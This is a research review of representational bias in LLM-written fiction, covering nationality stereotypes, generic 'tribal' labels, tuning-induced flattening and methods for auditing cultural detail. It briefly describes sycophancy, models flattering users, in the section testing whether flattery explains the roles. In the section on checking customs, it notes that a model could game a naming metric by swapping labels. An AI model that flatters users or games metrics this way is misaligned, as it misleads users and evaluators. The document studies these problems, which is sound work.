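An earlier version of the analysis by Nguyen, Suresh and Shieh, *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Nationalities Located in the Global South*, instead compared each country's share of the subordinated characters with its share of the world's population, and found "minimal harms of subordination". Sixteen countries had a share of these characters more than double their share of the population, and only seven of them were in the Global South. Ireland had the second-highest ratio, after Mexico.

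World population is also a poor standard for stories set in America. Mexicans make up between a fifth and a quarter of immigrants to the United States, so it isn't excessive that they were 18.4 percent of the subordinated characters in the 2026 analysis. French characters made up 12.4 percent, far more than France's share of immigrants. The models clearly put foreigners in the weaker role, but a simple count doesn't show that they did this more to characters from poor countries than to those from rich ones.

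The kinds of weaker role differ much more. The stories had 150 possible parts, such as the patient of a doctor or the friend of someone who pays a bill. Nguyen and colleagues worked out how often each country's characters had each part, and grouped countries with similar patterns. They measured the variety within a group by its entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of characters in part $i$. Entropy is easier to interpret as $2^H$, the number of equally common parts that would give the same variety. The last column of the table shows this number, which could be at most 150.

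| Countries in the group | Commonest part | Share | Equivalent number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee of an American software developer | 59.3% | 6.7 |
| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | Patient of an American doctor | 57.5% | 7.5 |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | Patient of an American nurse | 50.5% | 7.8 |
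| Fourteen countries, including France, Japan, Brazil and Canada | Friend who learns a life skill | 19.5% | 19 |
| China, Ecuador, Mexico, Romania, South Korea, Thailand, Venezuela | Struggling student in a foreign language class | 17.7% | 25 |

These stereotypes are quite specific and concern the roles characters play. In one of ChatGPT 4's stories, an American cardiologist saves a frail, unnamed girl at "a makeshift clinic in rural Guatemala". The Afghan stories are similar but also include a war.

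Pooling countries tends to increase variety, so the group of fourteen has an advantage over the groups of four. But pooling can't explain the gap between the second row, which has eight countries and the equivalent of 7.5 parts, and the last row, which has seven countries and the equivalent of 25. The last row also includes China, Mexico and three other Global Majority countries, so the models didn't limit every such country to one kind of part. Even in that row, the most common part was a student who needed help, such as Juan from Mexico, who is struggling in Spanish class.

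The method can show only a limited amount about generic labels because Nguyen and colleagues searched for countries. They acknowledge that this excludes Indigenous nations without a recognised state. A Sora or Muscogee character would count only if the story also mentioned a country.

### Whether flattery explains the roles

Language models tend to agree with and please their users, which researchers call sycophancy. A model might therefore treat the word "American" in a prompt as a sign that the user likes Americans, and make everyone else look weak by comparison. If so, naming Iran should make it favour Iranians in the same way.

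To test this, Nguyen and colleagues changed the prompts to ask for characters such as "a star student from Iran who mentors a struggling student". They used 50 prompts for each of 195 countries and collected 30 stories per prompt from GPT-4.1 Nano, for a total of 292,500. Only 172 stories gave a character a nationality other than the one in the prompt, and that character always had the weaker role, which the prompt made almost inevitable.

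The United States accounted for 21 of the 172, and the Netherlands came next with 6. Those 21 stories are 1.4 percent of the 1,500 American stories, compared with about 0.05 percent for the other 194 countries. A foreigner was about 27 times as likely to appear in the weaker role when the hero was American. Immigration alone doesn't explain this, because a larger share of people in Canada and Australia are foreign-born than in the United States, but neither country had more than six such stories.

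Flattery of whichever country the prompt names is therefore a poor explanation. But the test doesn't rule out that the model flatters users it treats as probably American because they write in English. Varying the information given to the model about the user, while keeping the story's country the same, could distinguish these two kinds of flattery. The American figure also comes from just 21 stories by one small model.

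GPT-4.1 Nano put foreigners in the weaker role less than half as often as the five older models did in their American stories, at 1.4 percent compared with 3.6 percent. Nguyen and colleagues calculate 1.8 percent for the older models, and argue from the similar rates that the change of model made little difference. But they divided 8,919 by all 500,000 stories, half of which were neutral and had no subordinated character. Dividing by the other 250,000 gives 3.6 percent. The newer model may be partly responsible for the lower rate, and so may the change of wording from "American" to "from the United States".

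Putting a Global Majority character in charge didn't remove every stereotype. The researchers looked for phrases that were especially common in one of the two sets of stories. The Global Majority stories had more "bustling market", "mango tree" and "eyes sparkling", while the others had more "final exam" and "semester end", although the prompts were otherwise the same. In a story about an Afghan insurance agent, insurance was "a foreign concept to many" in Kabul's marketplace.

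Nguyen and colleagues think these phrases suggest primitiveness. This is convincing for the insurance story but less so for the mango tree, since mangoes grow in many of these countries. The missing exams are harder to justify because students in Kenya and Vietnam take exams too.

### Whether some groups come out more alike

If a model has only a few stock traits and roles for a group, its stories about that group should resemble each other more than its stories about other groups do. Psychologists have found a similar bias in people, who tend to see lower-status groups as more uniform than dominant ones.

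Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2023. They asked for 30-word texts in 13 formats, such as a biography or a horror story, about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They collected 500 texts for each combination, or 52,000 in all. Another kind of language model, an encoder, then turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grammar. For two texts with lists $a$ and $b$, the similarity is

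$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and lower if they diverge. Among the stories about African American men, the two most similar both began "In a world divided by prejudice" and ended with the hero inspiring others to embrace unity.

On average, two texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more similar than two about White Americans. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. These differences are modest. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans about 60 percent of the time.

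Texts about White Americans were still the most varied when the researchers used six other ways of turning the texts into numbers. The margins of error are far too small, though, because the analysis treats 13 million pairs as separate observations when they come from only 52,000 texts. Part of the gap came from subject matter, since texts about minorities dealt more often with hardship. But they were also more alike when the researchers looked only at texts about hardship, or only at the rest. Another possible cause is that the model wrote "African American" into its texts more often than "White American", which would make the texts about African Americans more similar.

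Lee returned to the question in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), this time without an encoder. GPT-4 completed prompts about 18 features of everyday situations with a single word or expression, and the researchers compared how varied the answers were for each group. The standard formula for the probability of differentiation is

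$$P_d=1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers that are answer $i$. This is the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ. If a model gives one group "soup" 80 percent of the time and "rice" 20 percent, the value is 0.32, and if it gives another group each answer half the time, the value is 0.5.

Across five studies, the bias varied greatly with the situation and with small, arbitrary changes to the prompt. The paper suggests that the earlier result may reflect bias in the encoders rather than in the language model. For example, an encoder that learned less about African Americans might miss differences between texts about them.

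This failure to replicate weakens the earlier finding but doesn't refute it, because the second set of tests used a different model and one-word answers, which leave out nearly everything that makes two stories alike. Neither paper settles whether the bias exists in long stories. Lee and colleagues suspect the bias would be stronger for smaller groups such as Native Americans, but they didn't test any such groups.

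There is better evidence that models vary too little when they portray almost anyone. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compared four models with human respondents and found the models less varied on nearly all of the four measures used. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered a multiple-choice question 100 times, they tended to choose only three of the five options.

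*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports a similar result for American political opinions. In a real survey about abortion, at least 95 percent of respondents gave the same answer in 40 percent of the demographic subgroups. When GPT-4 and the largest Llama model answered on behalf of those subgroups, that level of agreement occurred in 80 percent of them.

These were survey answers, where a model may give the most likely reply, and a story leaves more room for variation. But if the same pattern appears in fiction, a model could write nearly the same "tribal" funeral every time without treating tribal families any differently from others. This would still be worse for the Sora than for White Americans, because most readers have many other sources of stories about White Americans but may never read another story about the Sora.

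## Why models leave out details they know

GPT-4 Turbo may have written "a tribal ritual" because it had learned too little about Odisha's peoples to name one. Or it may have learned the names and still not used them, perhaps because of how a model chooses among possible words, the tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, or the wording of the request.

Researchers have directly tested parts of all four explanations, but using quiz questions, toy sampling tasks, the names of gods and magazine fiction. None of these tests measured how often a story names a tribe, so applying any of the explanations to models' use of the word "tribal" is still conjecture.

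### A quiz made from the models' own mistakes

A model may call Bengali floor art "rangoli" because it never learned that Bengalis call it alpana. To check for missing knowledge, Bhagat and colleagues turned their annotators' complaints about Indian stories into a quiz, TALES-QA. GPT-4.1 read each marked passage with the annotator's comment and drafted a question that made sense without the story. Then 61 people who knew the language or region checked that each question was valid, concerned culture, and had a single correct answer. They could rewrite questions that failed, and the researchers dropped the ones that nobody fixed. This left 1,683 questions, 568 in English and 1,115 in Indian languages.

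In one story, the food at an Odia wedding included *pakhala*, or fermented rice, which Odia people don't usually serve at weddings. The quiz question lists *dalma*, *pakhala* and *chhena poda* and asks which is typically not served at wedding feasts.

The six models that wrote the stories correctly answered, on average, 76.9 percent of the English questions and 59.8 percent of the questions in Indian languages. The table also gives each model's accuracy on questions from its own stories.

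| Model | English, all | English, own errors | Indian languages, all | Indian languages, own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 78.0% | 74.1% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.2% | 86.7% | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4% | 75.7% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72.2% | 71.2% | 57.6% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 58.1% | 61.7% |
| Aya 32B | 69.4% | 72.2% | 41.0% | 36.5% |

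On average, the models scored almost the same on their own errors as on all the models' errors. They scored 76.3 percent on their own errors in English and 59.6 percent in Indian languages. If ignorance caused most of the errors, they should have done much worse on their own. Gemini is a partial exception. It scored 8 points lower on its own errors in English, so gaps in knowledge probably explain more of its mistakes than of the other models'.

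The scores are approximate. About 43 percent of the English questions are true/false or multiple choice, compared with 28 percent in Indian languages. If the multiple-choice questions have three options on average, random guessing would score about 17 percent in English and 12 percent in Indian languages, which would explain a little of the gap between the English and Indian-language scores. The answer key is also imperfect. When two people checked the same question, they agreed 82 percent of the time on whether the answer was correct, and 69 percent of the time on whether it was the only correct answer.

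A bigger limitation is that the quiz questions contain cues. The *pakhala* question mentions the wedding, names the dish and reveals that one of the three doesn't belong. Nothing in the story prompt suggested that the menu needed checking. The quiz therefore shows that a model can often retrieve a fact when cued, but not that it would recall the fact while writing a story.

Models may also know much less about small communities than the average suggests. The questions cover only what the annotators noticed, and the researchers hadn't asked the annotators for their caste or tribe. A model could do well on the food and festivals of Kerala without knowing anything about the Sora *guar*. Seth and colleagues don't report asking GPT-4 Turbo to list Odisha's tribes or describe a Sora funeral, so missing knowledge could still explain the "tribal" stories.

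Bhagat and colleagues conclude that most of the errors come from failing to apply stored knowledge, and leave the reason for this failure to future research. Their conclusion is reasonable for English but weaker for Indian languages, where the models got two in five questions wrong even with the cue.

### Recognising a name and producing it

A test of models' knowledge of mythology shows more clearly how much a cue matters. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) tested 18 open models, none larger than 35 billion parameters, on who fills 27 roles, such as the supreme sky god, in ten traditions, including Greek, Finnish, Indian and Chinese. Asked in English for a name, the models gave the right one 26 percent of the time on average. When they could choose from ten names, they were right 67 percent of the time.

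The researchers also examined the long lists of numbers that a model uses to represent each word as it processes text. They gave the models sentences containing a god's name and role but not the culture, and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to identify the culture from those numbers. The probe was right 79 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that the models distinguish the cultures internally but lose the distinction when they produce a word.

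This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The sentences given to the probe already contained the name, while the open question required the model to supply it. A classifier given only the names' spelling reached 60 percent, so spelling could account for much of the 79 percent. Someone might also recognise *guar* as a Sora word and still be unable to recall it. The gap between 67 and 26 percent is better evidence that recall is much harder than recognition, even when the question includes the culture's name.

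The paper also describes the models as replacing lesser-known gods with those of dominant traditions. They did this in the multiple-choice test, choosing the Greek counterpart in 49 percent of their errors on Roman gods. But when a model failed all five wordings of an open question, its five wrong answers began with the same word only 1.1 percent of the time. These scattered guesses are more like the invented caste names for Odisha than a single generic label.

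### Steering a model toward a culture

Researchers also look for unused knowledge by steering a model, which means altering its internal numbers while it writes. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) begins with the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when the question mentioned Japan.

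To steer a model, they recorded its internal numbers $h$ for prompts that included a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" and for the same prompts without it. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector $v$, which they added as the model generated each new word:

$$h' = h+\alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. In a test where Gemma 2 9B had to choose between an American city and a local one, it chose the local city 43 percent of the time without help and 100 percent when the prompt stated the country. Steering with a vector calculated only from questions about first names raised the unaided figure to 67 percent. That vector can hardly have supplied facts about cities, so the model must already have associated the cities with the countries. Steering also helped when the options came from several cultures, which suggests that it does more than push the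 model away from American answers.

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to bring out rarer details in creative writing. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into features that people can often interpret, such as one for olives and olive oil. For each of 22 countries, they found the most distinctive features and strengthened them as the model wrote. Two language models then compared the results with texts generated from prompts that named the country.

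With Gemma 2 9B, the judges found the steered text more faithful to the culture than text from the ordinary prompt in 48 percent of comparisons and less faithful in 24 percent. They found its cultural content rarer in 53 percent and less rare in 17 percent. For India, they found the content rarer in 21 of 25 comparisons. For Egypt, however, they found the steered text less faithful in 11 comparisons and more faithful in five, with nine ties.

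The faithfulness result partly reflects how Khanuja and colleagues chose the steering strength. For each country, they used the weakest steering that scored higher on culture than the prompt naming the country, so steering was likely to come out ahead. They didn't choose the strength by rarity, which makes the rarity result more convincing, although no one from the countries judged the texts. The two steering studies are good evidence that these models hold cultural details they don't use by default. But both studies cover only countries or national languages, so a rare detail for India could be a little-known sweet from Delhi rather than anything about the Sora.

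### One label against sixty-two names

Seth and colleagues conjectured that bias in language models is "winner-take-all", meaning that if a group has even a slight majority in the training data, nearly all the stories will be about that group. Their main evidence is that Muslims are nearly absent from GPT-4 Turbo's stories, but they couldn't compare the stories with the training data.

The arithmetic behind the idea is simple. Suppose option $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the relevant training text, and the model raises every share to a power $\gamma$ before it chooses:

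$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{\gamma}}{\sum_j p_j^{\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma=1$, the stories match the data. A higher $\gamma$ makes common options more frequent and rare ones less frequent. The table applies this to two made-up cases. In the first, a majority group accounts for 60 percent of the text and a minority for 40 percent. In the second, "tribal" accounts for 38 percent and the names of Odisha's 62 tribes for 1 percent each, so together the specific names are more likely than the generic label.

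| Power $\gamma$ | Stories about the majority group | Stories that say "tribal" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 79% |
| 2 | 69% | 96% |
| 4 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 96% | over 99.9% |

The majority group reaches 96 percent only at a power of about 8, while "tribal" reaches it at a power of 2. This is because the tribe names divide their share 62 ways, while "tribal" is a single label. In practice, some tribes are much better known than others, and a well-known name would remain at higher powers than the rest.

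Seth and colleagues attribute the effect to "likelihood maximization". They can't mean that GPT-4 Turbo always chose the most likely word, because they left the temperature at 1. Initial training also pushes the model's word probabilities toward the frequencies in the data, so $\gamma$ should start near 1. If something raises $\gamma$, it is most likely the tuning that follows.

Part of that tuning uses people's ratings of answers, and people seem to like familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that raters tend to favour the answers an untuned model finds more likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Tuning typically rewards text that raters like, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to its original probabilities $\pi_0$. For a reward $r(y)$, the best trade-off is

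$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If the preference for familiar text adds $a\ln\pi_0(y)$ to the reward, the original probability is raised to the power $1+a/\beta$. When $a$ and $\beta$ are equal, this power is 2, and "tribal" appears in 96 percent of the stories in the example. The formula applies to whole texts rather than single words, so the example is only a rough guide.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this kind of sharpening directly. They told GPT-4o to answer "A" 70 percent of the time and "B" 30 percent of the time, and it answered "A" all 200 times they asked. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70 and 30. They also asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78 percent of the answers were 42.

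They then used total variation distance to measure the problem at each stage of tuning in OLMo 2, an open model whose developers release every stage. This distance is 0 if the answers match the requested shares and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The distance rose from 0.236 before tuning to 0.321, 0.411 and finally 0.442. In another model family, Qwen2.5, further training without instructions, mostly on code, didn't make the answers worse, so the cause isn't simply more training.

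These results make winner-take-all more plausible, but a percentage given in a prompt is different from one a model learned from its training data. Generated stories also look less extreme. General Castes dominated GPT-4 Turbo's baseline birth stories but didn't account for nearly all of them. Sharpening isn't inevitable either, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models vary too much on some datasets.

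The detail a model chooses most often may not even have to be common in its training data. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model, using prompts like "Write a story." At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories, and over half the stories had a lighthouse.

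Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo 3's training data for the source of the pattern. The words were rare in the initial training data, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used in tuning, just under 4 percent, contained any of them. That share rose from 3.0 percent in the first stage of tuning to 8.0 and then 10.9 percent in the later stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) calls this an "end-to-end attribution." That overstates the finding, because Hamilton and Mimno didn't retrain the model without those stories to see whether the lighthouses disappeared.

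The lighthouse example is still evidence against the simplest version of winner-take-all, in which the largest group in the data wins. If a pattern found in a few percent of the tuning stories can become dominant, "tribal" could too, even if it was never the most common choice. Adding more text about the Sora might then have little effect unless some of it was included in the later stages of tuning.

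### What tuning does to fiction

The most detailed study of tuning and fiction is *Narrative Flattening* by Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026). They compared four versions of the same 32-billion-parameter OLMo model: the untuned base version, and the versions after training on example answers, on preferences between answers, and on tasks with checkable solutions. They took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a public website. They cut each story off at four points, from 40 to 90 percent of the way through, and had every version write five continuations from each point.

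They then compared the continuations with the original endings. For theme, they measured how much the meaning changed from one sentence to the next, and how much the size of those changes varied. For feeling, they used a classifier to assign an emotion to each sentence. For style, they measured how much the continuations of different stories differed. The table gives the results for the *New Yorker* stories.

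| Measure | Human endings | Before tuning | After all tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in thematic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variety of style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.52 |

Tuning made the stories more even, less emotional and more alike in style. It also erased most of the differences between the three sources. The share of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity varied by 17.8 percentage points across the human collections but by 3.3 across the tuned model's continuations. The base version wasn't close to human writing either, since its style varied six times as much as that of the human stories. The effect of the first tuning step is also hard to interpret, because the base version received only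 the unfinished story, while the tuned versions received an instruction to continue it.

None of these measures captures cultural detail. The style measure is designed to ignore content, so changing "Sora" to "tribal" throughout a story would barely affect it. A story about a Gadaba *go'ter* with thirteen buffaloes could have the same emotions and thematic jumps as one about a vague "tribal ceremony". Because the model always started from at least 40 percent of a human story, the original author had probably already named the people and the place. The study shows that tuning narrows fiction in general, but it is only a guess that community names disappear in the same way.

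Comparing the same four versions could test that guess. A base model can't reliably follow a request, but it can continue an opening such as "The funeral took place in a village in Odisha, among the". If it often continued with the name of a tribe and the tuned versions wrote "tribal people", tuning would be the likely cause. If the base version also wrote "tribal people", the cause would have to be in the original training text.

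Models could also leave out cultural details because their tuning data contains little cultural material. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million training examples as cultural or not. The model labelled 65 percent of a sample of initial training text as cultural, but only 12 percent of a popular set of instructions, 18 percent of a set used for preference tuning and 0.8 percent of a set for reasoning. The paper argues against assuming that models already know about culture and only need help expressing it. However, its figures also fit a model that learned many details early and then received little training in using them.

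The drop in cultural content between the initial training text and the tuning sets is probably smaller than it looks. The sample of initial training text covered 80 languages and was mostly not in English. In the tuning sets, the researchers labelled only the users' requests, so "write a story about a wedding" could be labelled as having no cultural content even if the answer had plenty. People also agreed only weakly on which English texts count as cultural. But the decline isn't just due to added maths and code, because even among texts on the humanities and arts, the cultural share fell from 88 percent to 49 percent in the instruction set.

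Tuning a model on cultural material may not restore the missing groups. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that as models came to match a culture's views more closely, their answers became less varied and moved toward the majority's preferences. A model tuned on Indian material might describe Hindu weddings better but mention the Sora even less.

Tuning is also unlikely to be the only reason that models' stories are alike. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) had annotators compare stories that people and models wrote from the same prompts. The annotators judged the models' stories more alike than the people's across model families, sizes and types of post-training, and raising the temperature did little to reduce the similarity.

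### What a bare request asks for

Finally, the model may be giving a reasonable answer to a vague request. Someone who wanted a story about a Sora funeral would normally mention the Sora. "A story about a death ritual from Odisha" could mean a story typical of the state, and a human author given the same request might also avoid anything too specific.

The best evidence for this comes from the stories in a study by Veselovsky and colleagues, who wrote 24 short story prompts, translated them, and ran each one 30 times with and without a sentence saying where the user lived. Stating the country made the stories more alike in all five models. On a scale where 1 is identical meaning, average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. A language model acting as judge also rated the stories with a stated country as more stereotyped.

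In Bengali, Gemma 2 9B's stories were less alike when the researchers steered the model than when the prompt stated the country. Their average similarity was 0.359 with steering, 0.400 with the country stated, and 0.367 with neither. The judge also found the steered stories less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture than those with the country stated. This suggests that a model writes more about what is typical of a culture when the prompt names it than when the model is steered toward it internally. But the differences are small, and steering worked less well than stating the country on the quiz tasks. The steered stories might therefore be more varied partly because fewer of them were about Bengali life.

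A single clause in a prompt may also determine whether a model names communities. When Seth and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to mention caste, its stories from Odisha included names such as Khandayat, so it could name at least some of the state's communities. Experiments with fuller prompts offer some evidence too, but if a prompt adds cultural facts, the result can't show whether the model had left out details because the request was vague or because it lacked the knowledge. Changing only the audience would be a cleaner test. If "for readers who grew up in the Sora hills" produced a *guar* and "for visitors to Odisha" produced a tribal dance, the model would have had the detail available in both cases. The first prompt does supply the name Sora, which "for readers from the village where it is set" would avoid.

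## How to detect generic labels and missing detail in a set of stories

To measure how often a model uses generic labels, a tester can generate many stories, extract the words for the characters' identities, sort those words, look up the names and then the customs, and ask people from the community to read a sample. Seth and colleagues stopped after looking up the caste names in GPT-4 Turbo's stories. Looking up the customs too would help expose label substitution.

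### Collecting the stories

Every story should come from a fresh session with the same prompt, so that earlier stories can't influence later ones. The tester should also record the model's version and the date, because companies often change their models without saying so.

Given a request for "a story about a tribal family", the model may simply repeat the word "tribal", so the prompt shouldn't supply the label. A request for "a story about a death ritual in Odisha" avoids this, but many of the stories will have no tribal characters. When GPT-4 Turbo had to mention caste, 16 percent of its baseline death stories from Odisha involved a Scheduled Tribe. At that rate, collecting 100 such stories would take about 625 requests. The other 525 stories are worth keeping because they show how often the model leaves these groups out.

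### Extracting the identity terms

The next step is to list every term a story uses for its characters' identity, such as "tribal", "Adivasi", "Sora" or "the hill people". The quickest way is a text search, like the one Shieh and colleagues ran for both broad terms such as "Native American" and the names of particular nations.

Someone still has to read the matches. "Native American" produced 109 matches, but in 68 of them it was only a historical topic for a class to study, so a count alone would have made Native American characters look more than twice as common as they were. In 19 stories the term was linked to the more powerful role, and 18 of those were about someone teaching an antique hobby. In one, by ChatGPT 4, a man called Dale shows a New Yorker how to make dream catchers. "Inuit" appeared in 13 stories, always linked to the weaker role, and 12 of them were about a sick patient.

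A sensible rule for testers is to count an identity term only if the narrator applies it to a main character. This excludes terms that appear only in history lessons, in descriptions of minor characters such as passing traders, or in dialogue.

A search for known names also can't find invented ones. Searching GPT-4 Turbo's stories for every caste on the official lists, for example, could miss the "Dashkumar". To catch such names, a person has to read the stories or a language model has to extract the identity terms. Shieh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 150 hand-labelled examples to extract characters' first names. On a test set of 4,600 stories, 98.1 percent of the names it extracted were correct (its precision), and it found 99.3 percent of the names in the stories (its recall). Identity terms are probably harder to extract because some are ordinary phrases like "the hill people".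 Anyone who automates this step should check it against a few hundred stories coded by hand.

### Sorting the terms and checking the names

The tester classifies each term as generic, specific or unverifiable, and has to decide in advance how narrow a term must be to count as specific. "Inuit" is narrower than "Native American" but still covers peoples from Alaska to Greenland. For Odisha, the state's list of 62 recognised tribes is a convenient standard, although "Gadaba" would then count as specific even though it covers two groups.

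The names to search for come first from official lists, then from ethnographic sources, which are books and articles by anthropologists who have lived with the peoples they describe. The search has to allow for different spellings. The Sora also appear in print as Saora and Savara, and an exact search for "Sora" would miss both. A table of known variants for each name is safer than a rule that accepts any one-letter difference, which would confuse the Kora with the Koya, two separate tribes on Odisha's list.

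"Unverifiable" is a better label than "invented" for a name that turns up nowhere, because the search can miss real communities. If it misses a tenth of them, it misses about two for every 20 it finds.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 100 stories about tribal characters. Of these, 70 say only "tribal", 20 name a community on the official list, and 10 give a name the tester can't find anywhere. The verified naming rate is 20 percent.

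Another 100 stories from the same model would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the model's true rate. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ stories, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With $\hat p=0.2$ and $n=100$, the range is about 13 to 29 percent. The Wilson formula is better than the usual "plus or minus" for rare events. If none of the 100 stories named a community, the usual formula would put the true rate at exactly zero, while Wilson's allows for anything up to 3.7 percent.

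| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories that say only "tribal" | 70 of 100 | 70% | 60–78% |
| Stories that name a listed community | 20 of 100 | 20% | 13–29% |
| Unverifiable names, among all names given | 10 of 30 | 33% | 19–51% |
| Stories with a listed name and a matching custom | 6 of 100 | 6% | 3–12% |

The unverifiable share is uncertain because only 30 stories give a name. A tester comparing two models would need about 290 stories from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between naming rates of 20 and 30 percent.

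### Checking the customs

The table's last row gives the rate of supported detail, which is 6 percent. It comes from checking what the characters do against ethnographic sources. Only 6 of the 20 stories with a listed name describe a custom that a source records for that community.

Some of the other 14 may have no specific custom to look up, only drums, dancing and a wise elder. Others may have another group's custom, such as a Sora family holding a *go'ter*. It is best to count these two problems separately. A custom that no source mentions isn't necessarily false, since anthropologists have written far more about some tribes than others.

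If the naming rate were the only measure, swapping labels would be enough to improve a set of stories' score. Replacing "tribal" with "Sora" throughout the 70 generic stories would raise the verified naming rate from 20 to 90 percent without changing how any funeral is described. A model trained to raise this rate might learn to do little more than substitute labels.

It is harder, but possible, to raise supported detail this way. If a generic story includes a buffalo and a memorial stone, calling the mourners either Sora or Gadaba makes both details correct. The check should therefore give more weight to customs that distinguish one people from another, such as the Sora custom of questioning the dead.

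The tester can check for such luck by randomly reassigning the 20 names among the 20 stories and counting how many now have a matching custom. If 6 stories matched with their original names and about 5 match after shuffling, the model's choice of name has little to do with its choice of customs. If only 1 matches, the model is connecting the two. Shuffling changes nothing if all 20 stories name the same tribe, so the tester should also report how many different communities the stories name.

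### Asking people from the community

Some errors can't be found by checking lists or books, so people from the community should read a sample of the stories. In the example, the sample could be all 30 stories with names and perhaps 20 of the generic ones. The readers might recognise some of the ten names that the tester couldn't find.

They should belong to the community in the story, not just to the same state, and each story should have at least two readers.

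Readers who can only highlight mistakes cannot mark a missing detail. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) largely avoided this problem in *Toward Cultural Alignment*. They recruited 19 people from five African communities to read 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes, written by seven models including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The readers marked words and parts of pictures that fitted their community and those that didn't, then scored each story as a whole from 0 to 100. Of the 9,386 marks on the text, 86 percent were for things that fitted. A story with few marks of either kind is probably generic, and readers can reflect that in the overall score.

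The researchers also held three group discussions with each community, including one about stories the readers had disagreed on. Some readers complained about stories that had no errors but also no local detail. An AmaXhosa reader from South Africa described one as "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". Others objected to what the researchers call forced insertion, where a correct name or term has no connection to the rest of the story. One such story would have passed a check for specific names, but its single Kikuyu name appeared among details from other cultures and felt "thrown in".

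### Finding the words typical of one set

Reading takes time, but the log-odds score can help readers decide where to look. Seth and colleagues used it to find words typical of one set of stories. Cheng and colleagues also looked for distinguishing words. They found higher rates of racial stereotypes in descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than in descriptions people wrote from the same prompts.

To look for label substitution, a tester could compare stories about two named communities. Suppose there are 50 stories about the Sora and 50 about the Gadaba, with 25,000 words in each set. "Sora" occurs 150 times in the Sora set and never in the other, which gives it a score of about 7. "Stone" occurs 30 times in one set and 28 times in the other, for a score of about 0.15. If only the communities' names score above 2, the two sets probably describe much the same funeral. If "shaman" and "sorcery"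 also score highly for the Sora, and "rice" and "brass" for the Gadaba, the stories describe different rites.

The method is bad at finding rare details, though. Because the formula adds in each word's overall count, a word that occurs in only one set can never look more than about twice as common there. With two sets of equal size, such a word has to occur at least 12 times to reach 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. If two of the Sora stories mentioned the *guar* three times each, the word would score only about 1.4 and wouldn't stand out, even though those may be the two best stories in the set.

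Log-odds also can't detect a word that is equally common in both sets. If a model writes "tribal" as often in its baseline stories as in its diversity stories, the score will be close to zero even if the word is in every story. The tester has to count generic labels directly.

### Language models as judges

A language model could read thousands of stories in an afternoon, but how well this works depends heavily on what the model has to judge.

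Models do well when the question has a definite answer. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from 57 communities, models and people both judged whether answers were correct. The comparison uses Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

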